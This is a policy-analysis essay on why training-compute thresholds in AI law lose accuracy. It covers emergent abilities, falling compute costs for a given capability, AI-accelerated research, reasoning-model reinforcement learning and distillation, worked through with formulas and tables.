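Legislators care about what a model can do, and loss is a weaker guide to that. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in capability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that extrapolating smaller models' scores is not enough to predict such an ability.

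Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an addition problem has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The score stays near zero and then shoots up, even though the skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the jump in addition scores disappeared. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this fully settled the matter.

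*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth score can improve even when a model gets no better at answering the questions. The Brier score, one of the smooth measures in the dispute, adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On a test with four options per question, where each option is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is better, although neither model's answers depend on the question.

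The same study compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), it concluded that an ability appears when loss reaches a tipping point, and that the jump remains even with smooth scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also lists tasks where changing the score does not make progress predictable, including modular arithmetic (calculating with remainders) and French-to-English translation.

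Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about some tasks and wrong about others. Their argument is useful to regulators either way, because giving models partial credit on a task can provide early warning. An official who tracks how often a model completes each step of a cyberattack would see progress well before any model completed a whole attack. This works only if someone has broken the dangerous task into steps and kept testing models on them.

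Sudden jumps are only one way a prediction can fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a simple curve linked loss to performance for 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, as loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then dropped, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

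Measuring loss on different text could also reverse a result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. For a question-answering task called CoQA, the collection that looked better when they measured loss on ordinary web pages looked worse when they measured it on computer code. They then compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and found different trends on three of them. On a test of common sense, one group's model scores rose steadily while the other's rose and fell.

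The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, and some irregular results may reflect noisy tests or models too similar in loss to show a trend. It therefore does not mean that frontier models surprise their makers 61% of the time. Lourie and colleagues also accept that two models with the same pretraining loss tend to perform about equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. They expect better methods to make some of the tasks with irregular results predictable.

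*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) has since made some progress on this by training a neural network to forecast the accuracy of language models on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. Both errors are small enough for the forecasts to be useful for planning. But the network requires data on how a model's accuracy has changed so far, so it can only forecast the rest of a training run that is already under way. A compute threshold requires forecasts of runs that have not yet begun.

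Pretraining formulas also leave out capability gains made after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general capability index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when companies began to train models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these reasoning models.

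*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, which is closer to what a regulator needs than the average. This upper limit stayed mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where it kept rising. A legislator could therefore trust a threshold based on most of the tested abilities more than one based on mathematics. But the stability is hard to reconcile with other evidence that developers need less compute each year to reach the same performance.

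## The falling compute cost of a given capability

Developers need less training compute each year to reach the same capability, because training methods and data keep improving. Estimates of the reduction range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. A legislator can use this rate to calculate how soon training runs below a compute threshold will produce a capability that only the largest runs produce today.

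### The first estimates

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition had fallen. They rebuilt popular open-source models released after AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and checked how much compute each needed to match its accuracy. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year. In translation from English to French, a 2017 model matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a reduction of almost fourfold a year, so the rate depended heavily on the task.

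Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made a similar estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Relying mostly on published results, they found about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a known size, amount of training data, date and loss on standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of Chinchilla's formula in which each parameter and each token of data counts for more every year. Training compute is proportional to size times data, so the two improvements multiply. For example, if effective size and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

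The preferred formula in "Algorithmic progress in language models" implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The ten best of about 90 formulas tested gave a similar average but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

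Such wide intervals are justified because training budgets grew while methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The fitted rate implies a saving of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but the data do not directly show a saving of even 10,000-fold. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal review of the evidence, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

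### Current estimates and why they differ

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability by test scores instead of loss. They placed 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, then related each model's position to its training compute:

S = k × ln(C) + b

S is the capability score, C is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, a developer could keep S constant while ln(C) fell by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 a year, which is the same as dividing the compute by e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

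The weak point is k, because estimating it requires models of different sizes that share a training recipe, and Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama. With the first two families, the estimated compute needed for a given capability fell fivefold and fourfold a year. With Llama 3.1, it fell twentyfold. Extra compute seemed to add less capability in Llama 3.1, which increased the share of the industry's progress attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to drop it. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

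*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate in common use. For each of 13 levels on a capability index, Scher found the models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. A weighted average of the slopes gave an almost 60-fold reduction per year, and the median gave a 16-fold reduction. But some lines had only two or three points, and the estimated yearly reduction was twofold at one level and about 30,000-fold at the next level down.

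A reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high average. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at sixteenfold, and the reader withdrew the objection. The reader still distrusted the method but forecast a fairly similar rate, with the compute needed for one recent level of performance falling about 13-fold over the following year. Scher's own overall estimate was twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

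Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, gives the full range as 3 to 60 times a year. The figures at the two ends measure different things:

| | About 3 times a year | About 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2012–2023 | 2023–2025 |
| Training covered | Pretraining | Pretraining and post-training |
| Measure of capability | Loss on standard texts | Index of ten benchmarks |
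| Method | One formula for all models | A separate line for each capability level |

Newer models often learn from the outputs of stronger ones, and estimates of their training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute. Ho and colleagues removed such models from their 2025 data, whereas Scher wanted to include this kind of gain. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would make the reduction in compute look larger than it is in practical work.

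Differences between companies can also look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI probably already had better methods than xAI when Grok 4 came out. Treating the fivefold saving as one month's progress would imply a 244 million-fold saving in a year.

Scher distinguishes how fast others can catch up with an existing capability from how fast better methods improve the best models. A compute threshold fails when others catch up by any route the law doesn't count. The estimate of threefold a year leaves out post-training and most of the gains from copying stronger models, so it is probably too low for judging a threshold today. The sixtyfold estimate depends on a few steep trend lines. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and anything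 between sixfold and twentyfold seems reasonable.

### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with C₀ operations, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it needs C₀ ÷ g^t operations. It reaches a threshold T when C₀ ÷ g^t = T, which happens after

t = log₁₀(C₀ ÷ T) ÷ log₁₀(g) years

If a capability first takes 10^26 operations and the threshold is 10^25, the numerator is 1, so the lifetime is 1 ÷ log₁₀(g).

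| Yearly saving (g) | log₁₀(g) | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.477 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.778 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 1.778 | 0.6 |

The highest rate is 20 times the lowest, but the longest lifetime is less than four times the shortest, because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate. The threshold therefore needs a review within about two years, whichever estimate of g is right.

The lifetime also depends on the gap between C₀ and T. If legislators set a threshold at exactly the compute that a dangerous capability needs today, the first improvement in methods lets a developer reach that capability with compute below the threshold. A threshold has to start lower to last longer. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a threshold that lasts five years would have to start 6^5, or 7,776, times below the compute that the capability first needed. For a capability that appeared at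 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10^22, less than a twentieth of what GPT-3 took to train in 2020, and the law would cover a great many harmless models.

Like compute thresholds, encryption keys become outdated over time, but they start with a much larger safety margin. Lenstra and Verheul's margin for RSA-2048 shrinks at about the rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 for the compute a language model needs to reach a given capability. The RSA-2048 margin started at a factor of about 20 billion, so it lasts for decades, while a tenfold margin would last a little over two years at that rate.

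*The Closing Window* looks further ahead, to a time when a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and governments could no longer control training through compute. One A100 running for a year at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^21 operations. By the formula, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take only that many after about nine years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or six years if it fell sixfold. This is a long extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their results are not strong evidence that extremely small models can ever match much larger ones.

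### Savings that come in jumps and grow with scale

The formula assumes that the compute requirement falls at a steady rate. Ho and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing the rate before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the split at 2017 showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards, but they had too little data to rule out smaller changes. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues also detected the acceleration of April 2024, but its test detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

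Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual innovations behind the savings. They replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to the transformer, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, so combining published improvements one by one exaggerates the total.

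They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. For a lower loss, which takes a larger model, it needed 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the typical compute of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the saving, 2012–2023 | Factor |
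|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The total saving in compute is about 2.1-fold a year, and two innovations account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with around 10^16 operations, the total saving over the same period could be as little as twentyfold, or 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than Moore's law. A developer with a small budget therefore gains much less from the same discoveries. A tenfold drop in required compute takes 3.1 years at 2.1-fold a year and more than eight years at 1.3-fold.

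The experiments behind these results were tiny. An A100 at top speed does 10^16 operations in about half a minute, and the largest model had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated by several orders of magnitude. The study tested no improvements in training data and nothing from after 2023. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the measured saving, since capabilities have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. All the developers near a legal threshold are very large by the standards of these experiments, so the penalty for being small should matter much more to a university than to a company training at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26.

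Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on which older model is used for comparison. As developers scale up a modern transformer, its advantage over an LSTM with the same compute budget grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, which implies no yearly progress. Legislators care about savings relative to today's best models, which all use the transformer already. A rate that mostly reflects developers abandoning the LSTM may not continue. This could also help explain the mostly stable upper limit on performance in *Prescriptive Scaling*.

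If a few large innovations produce most of the reduction in compute, the average rate is a poor predictor of the reduction in any particular year. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by an average of threefold a year for four years, or 81-fold in total, and 27-fold of this comes from one new design at the start of the fourth year. A threshold with a tenfold margin would then last three years, instead of the 2.1 that the formula gives, and would fail as soon as developers adopted the new design. Regulators would have had almost no warning from the earlier reductions.

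### Who gains from the savings

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects of cheaper capability. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including those who spend the most, can reach a higher level with the same budget.

Suppose one company trains with 10^26 operations and another with 10^25, and methods improve sixfold a year. After 1.3 years the smaller company can match the larger one's original model. By then the larger company can achieve with 10^26 operations what would have taken 10^27 at the start, so it is still ahead by a factor of ten. The larger company will usually discover new capabilities first, and the smaller one will follow after a fairly constant delay.

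The access effect is stronger when measured in money than in operations, because chips get cheaper too. By Heim and Koessler's estimates of chip prices, a capability that costs $70 million to train at 10^26 operations would cost about $4.6 million after 1.3 years at a sixfold saving.

How quickly a threshold fails therefore depends on its purpose. A fixed threshold can give early warning of new capabilities for years, as long as the leading developers train above it. But if legislators want it to cover everyone who has a dangerous capability, it fails on the schedule the formula gives, because of the access effect. Even early warning is less reliable than Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument implies, since Anthropic trained some of its leading 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

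Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers should test their models for new risks and share what they find, and that governments should use the delay before rivals catch up to prepare defences. For a rival with a tenth of the compute, that delay is about 15 months if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, and less than seven months if it falls sixtyfold a year.

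### Acceleration at Anthropic

The compute needed for a given capability may now be falling faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. The assessment drew on internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and on about 15 interviews.

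METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

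The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Either way, a regulator should hesitate to assume a doubling across the whole industry.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

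Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to weigh it. Even with inside access, it is hard to date a change of pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that it is "plausible" that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

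If methods improve twice as fast, the compute needed for a given capability falls as much in one year as it otherwise would in two. That squares g, so a sixfold annual reduction becomes 36-fold, and the lifetime halves. The table gives the number of years until a capability that first took 10^26 operations needs only 10^25.

| Yearly saving at the old pace | Old pace | 1.3 times as fast | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
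|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

METR measured how fast one company's best models improve, not how fast the compute needed for an old capability falls, so the table is accurate only if the two speed up together. The effect on savings could also be larger than the table shows. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 figures, the best models gained 0.55 points a year, about 0.30 from better methods and data and 0.25 from larger training runs. If the total doubled to 1.10 while the contribution from larger runs stayed the same, methods and data would contribute 0.85, nearly three times their earlier contribution. The lifetime at a sixfold saving would then fall from 1.3 years to less than six months.

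### The compute that research needs

Limits on compute may do little to slow the research that makes thresholds go out of date. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how many operations it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, or 1/250,000 of the European threshold. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without a full training run.

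Barnett then estimated that about half of these innovations would have been possible under a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a limit of eight H100s (a later Nvidia chip than the A100). Researchers would also have adapted to a limit by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner, so its effect might have been even weaker.

Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical such innovation will take 10^24 operations in 2028, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some innovations have an advantage that grows with scale, those tests may matter a great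 deal, because such innovations can look unimpressive in a small experiment. A strict cap on compute could then cause developers to miss some of the most important discoveries, but the thresholds now in law place duties on large runs without banning them.

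## Reasoning models and capability added after pretraining

Since late 2024, AI developers have added much of their models' new capability after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, let them reason longer before answering, and train small models on the outputs of large ones. Legislators did not have these methods in mind when they set compute thresholds. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and staff from Google DeepMind, reports that pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act.

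### How a model learns to reason

This kind of reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises with known solutions or programs that must pass a test. The developer starts with a pretrained model and repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
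2. A program checks the answers and scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If a model gets two of eight attempts right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. In a common version of the method, each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The pretrained model must therefore already solve some of the problems.

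The program checks only the answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Attempts in which the model rechecks a step or tries a second approach are correct more often, and training strengthens those habits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, this way without any worked examples, and the model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens per problem to thousands.

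### The results for o1 and R1

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives its scores on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. For the scores in the last column, the model answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer.

| Model | One answer | Most common of 64 answers |
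|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

o1 scored 93% when a separate scoring model chose among 1,000 of its answers. The extra answers helped o1 more than they helped GPT-4o, so the benefit of inference compute depends on the model's training.

OpenAI also plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used for reasoning. Both curves rose smoothly on a logarithmic compute scale, so each further gain in accuracy took several times as much compute as the last. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes, so outsiders could not work out how much compute either gain required.

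The improvement was uneven, with the largest gains in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Between GPT-4o and o1, scores with one answer per question rose from 50.6% to 77.3% on a set of difficult science questions, but only from 88.0% to 90.8% on the broader MMLU exam. On some writing tasks, human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, with a full description of the method and a model that anyone could download. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero's score on AIME had risen from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The finished R1 scored 79.8% in DeepSeek's tests, compared with 79.2% for o1.

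Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek's own figures are about 101,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning and 2.66 million for pretraining, a ratio of about 4%. By either estimate, a small addition to training compute produced most of the improvement.

### Why more inference compute helps

Longer reasoning lets a model break a problem into steps and correct mistakes before it answers. Repeated attempts help for a simpler reason. If a model succeeds with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

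1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a success. A student with 100 different answers to an exam question may not know which is right, but someone attacking a computer network can see when an attempt has worked.

OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming contests. Under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

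Answering a single question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for training. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so at two operations per parameter, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 7 × 10^14 operations. Inference would match the compute of R1's pretraining only after more than four billion such answers.

Tools can also add capability without any training. Epoch AI notes that o3 performs significantly better with tools, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, makes its underlying model far better at programming.

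### DeepSeek and GPT-5 against the thresholds

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the formula gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Adding 20% for reinforcement learning brings the total to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 39% of the European threshold, for a model that matched o1 on AIME.

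Substitution was only part of the reason. Before DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, V3 had already scored 39% on AIME, about four times GPT-4o's score. That lead mostly reflects better training methods and data. Reinforcement learning then roughly doubled V3's score. A regulator who corrected the threshold only for better pretraining would still have underestimated R1.

GPT-5, an example from a larger developer, was released in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had previously increased pretraining compute about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and roughly another tenfold for GPT-4.5, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*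 calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the trend.

Epoch AI's explanation is that the new post-training methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training matches the performance from spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the old post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time, data and experiments than competition with Anthropic and others allowed.

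At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $200 million buys about 3 × 10^26, which would put GPT-4.5 above every threshold. Public figures are too rough to determine whether GPT-5 used a tenth as much compute, which would put it above the European threshold but below the American ones, or half as much, which would put it above them all.

The drop applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

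### How developers divide training compute in 2026

Developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In 2025 Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Evidence from 2026 shows that this has happened in at least one company, but not for every reasoning model.

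The most detailed public record is for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip-hours for each stage. The larger reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 1.12 million chip-hours to reach the point where the reasoning and non-reasoning versions split, and another 97,000 to finish. The last stage, mostly reinforcement learning, was about 8% of the final run.

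Its share of operations, the unit that compute thresholds use, was much smaller:

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Write the attempts | 2 × 32 billion × 18.7 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Learn from them | 6 × 32 billion × 18.7 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10^21 |
| Pretraining | 1.05 million chip-hours at a quarter of top speed | about 9 × 10^23 |

Reinforcement learning added only about half a percent to the operation count, or somewhat more if the team discarded many attempts. The gap between half a percent and 8% arises because a model writes its attempts one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently, and because the chips that did the learning spent about 75% of their time waiting for new attempts. Larger companies probably waste less, but Epoch AI still assumes that chips reach only 5–20% of their top speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining.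 A threshold in operations therefore gives reinforcement learning less weight than its cost would suggest.

At the other extreme, Cursor, which makes programming software, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than the original developer used to pretrain the underlying model, according to the digital agency Digital Applied. Composer only has to write software, so this is weak evidence of how best to divide compute between pretraining and post-training for a general-purpose model.

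Experiments on small models suggest that the best division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to play chess and then applied reinforcement learning with chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, found that this share first rises and then falls as the budget grows, and that pretraining should always get the most compute. The two results are compatible if the chess budgets were too small for the share to start falling.

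Leading companies have also returned to pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and GPT-5, so all of its progress for 18 months came from post-training. The loss figures that Cotra and Denain examined show OpenAI's pretrained models improving quickly again in 2026.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Ordinary text shows a student only which token came next. A teacher can also supply the probability it gives to every other token, which shows the student which alternatives were nearly as good. Alternatively, the teacher can write worked solutions, and the student trains on them as text.

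DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, benefited from R1's training without repeating it and scored 72.6% on AIME. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of the same size, that model scored 47.0%.

Suppose training a teacher model takes 3 × 10^25 operations, running it to produce examples takes 10^24, and training a student model on those examples takes 4 × 10^24. The student's ability depends on all three, which total 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The student's own count is 4 × 10^24, or 5 × 10^24 if the law includes the production of training data, as the AI Act does. Both counts are below the European threshold.

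Adding the teacher's full compute to each student's count would count the same training ten times if the teacher had ten students, and even a tiny model that only sorts emails would exceed the threshold. Developers who buy a rival's outputs may also be unable to find out how much compute the teacher used.

### What a law can count

The three methods affect a legal count differently.

| Source of capability | Where most of the operations take place | Effect on the model's training count |
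|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | In the developer's own training run | Raises it, if the law includes post-training |
| Longer reasoning and repeated attempts | Wherever someone runs the model | None |
| Distillation | In the teacher's training | Appears in the teacher's count instead |

Reinforcement learning is the easiest of these to include. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), citing a clarification on Twitter, reports that Anthropic already counted it when stating that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to count the separate models that some developers train to grade a model's attempts.

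Adding the operations together also treats them as equally valuable. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o, which scored 48% on a science test, with o1 at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 77% after extra training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed the score very little. A law could give reinforcement learning a higher weight, as the 2006 export formula did for vector processors, but nobody has measured what the weight should be.

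A law that left out reinforcement learning could give companies an incentive to get more from it, and reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Kaplan raised this objection to limits on pretraining loss, and Lorica (2026) repeats it in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Inference compute does not belong in a training count because it depends on how people use the model after training. The same model could answer a student in two seconds and work for a week on a company's software. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that o1-preview and o1-mini would probably have escaped SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed the bill in the same month that OpenAI released the two models.

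Cost limits how far inference can replace training, since a developer pays for training once but inference costs money every time the model is used. The philosopher Toby Ord sees this as a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Regulators should therefore expect that capabilities only wealthy users can afford at first will become widely available later.

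### Whether pretraining compute is still a useful signal

In January 2025, Caputo set out the case against relying on training compute. As long as pretraining drove progress, a government could watch the few companies that bought huge numbers of chips and use scaling laws to roughly forecast what each run would produce. Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the limit of what developers can achieve by scaling pretraining alone. If developers reach it, they will look for other ways to improve capability, and more companies will be able to compete, using more varied methods. Regulators will then lose both their short list of companies to watch and their forecasts.

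Caputo proposes requiring more transparency, monitoring other inputs such as data, inference compute and new algorithms, and strengthening the agencies that do this work. The case for monitoring other inputs holds whether or not further scaling of pretraining still improves models, because o1 and R1 gained their abilities from reinforcement learning.

The main reply is that post-training works only on a good pretrained model. Pachocki holds that other methods mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from pretraining. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues support this. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and found that pretraining loss predicted well how a model would perform after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter language model they trained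 on mathematics. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that Cursor also found that lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning in a commercial product.

In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning made models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but it barely changed the larger models' chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining often increased that chance by more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred, but on hard ones it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never made before. It therefore did more than make existing skills reliable.

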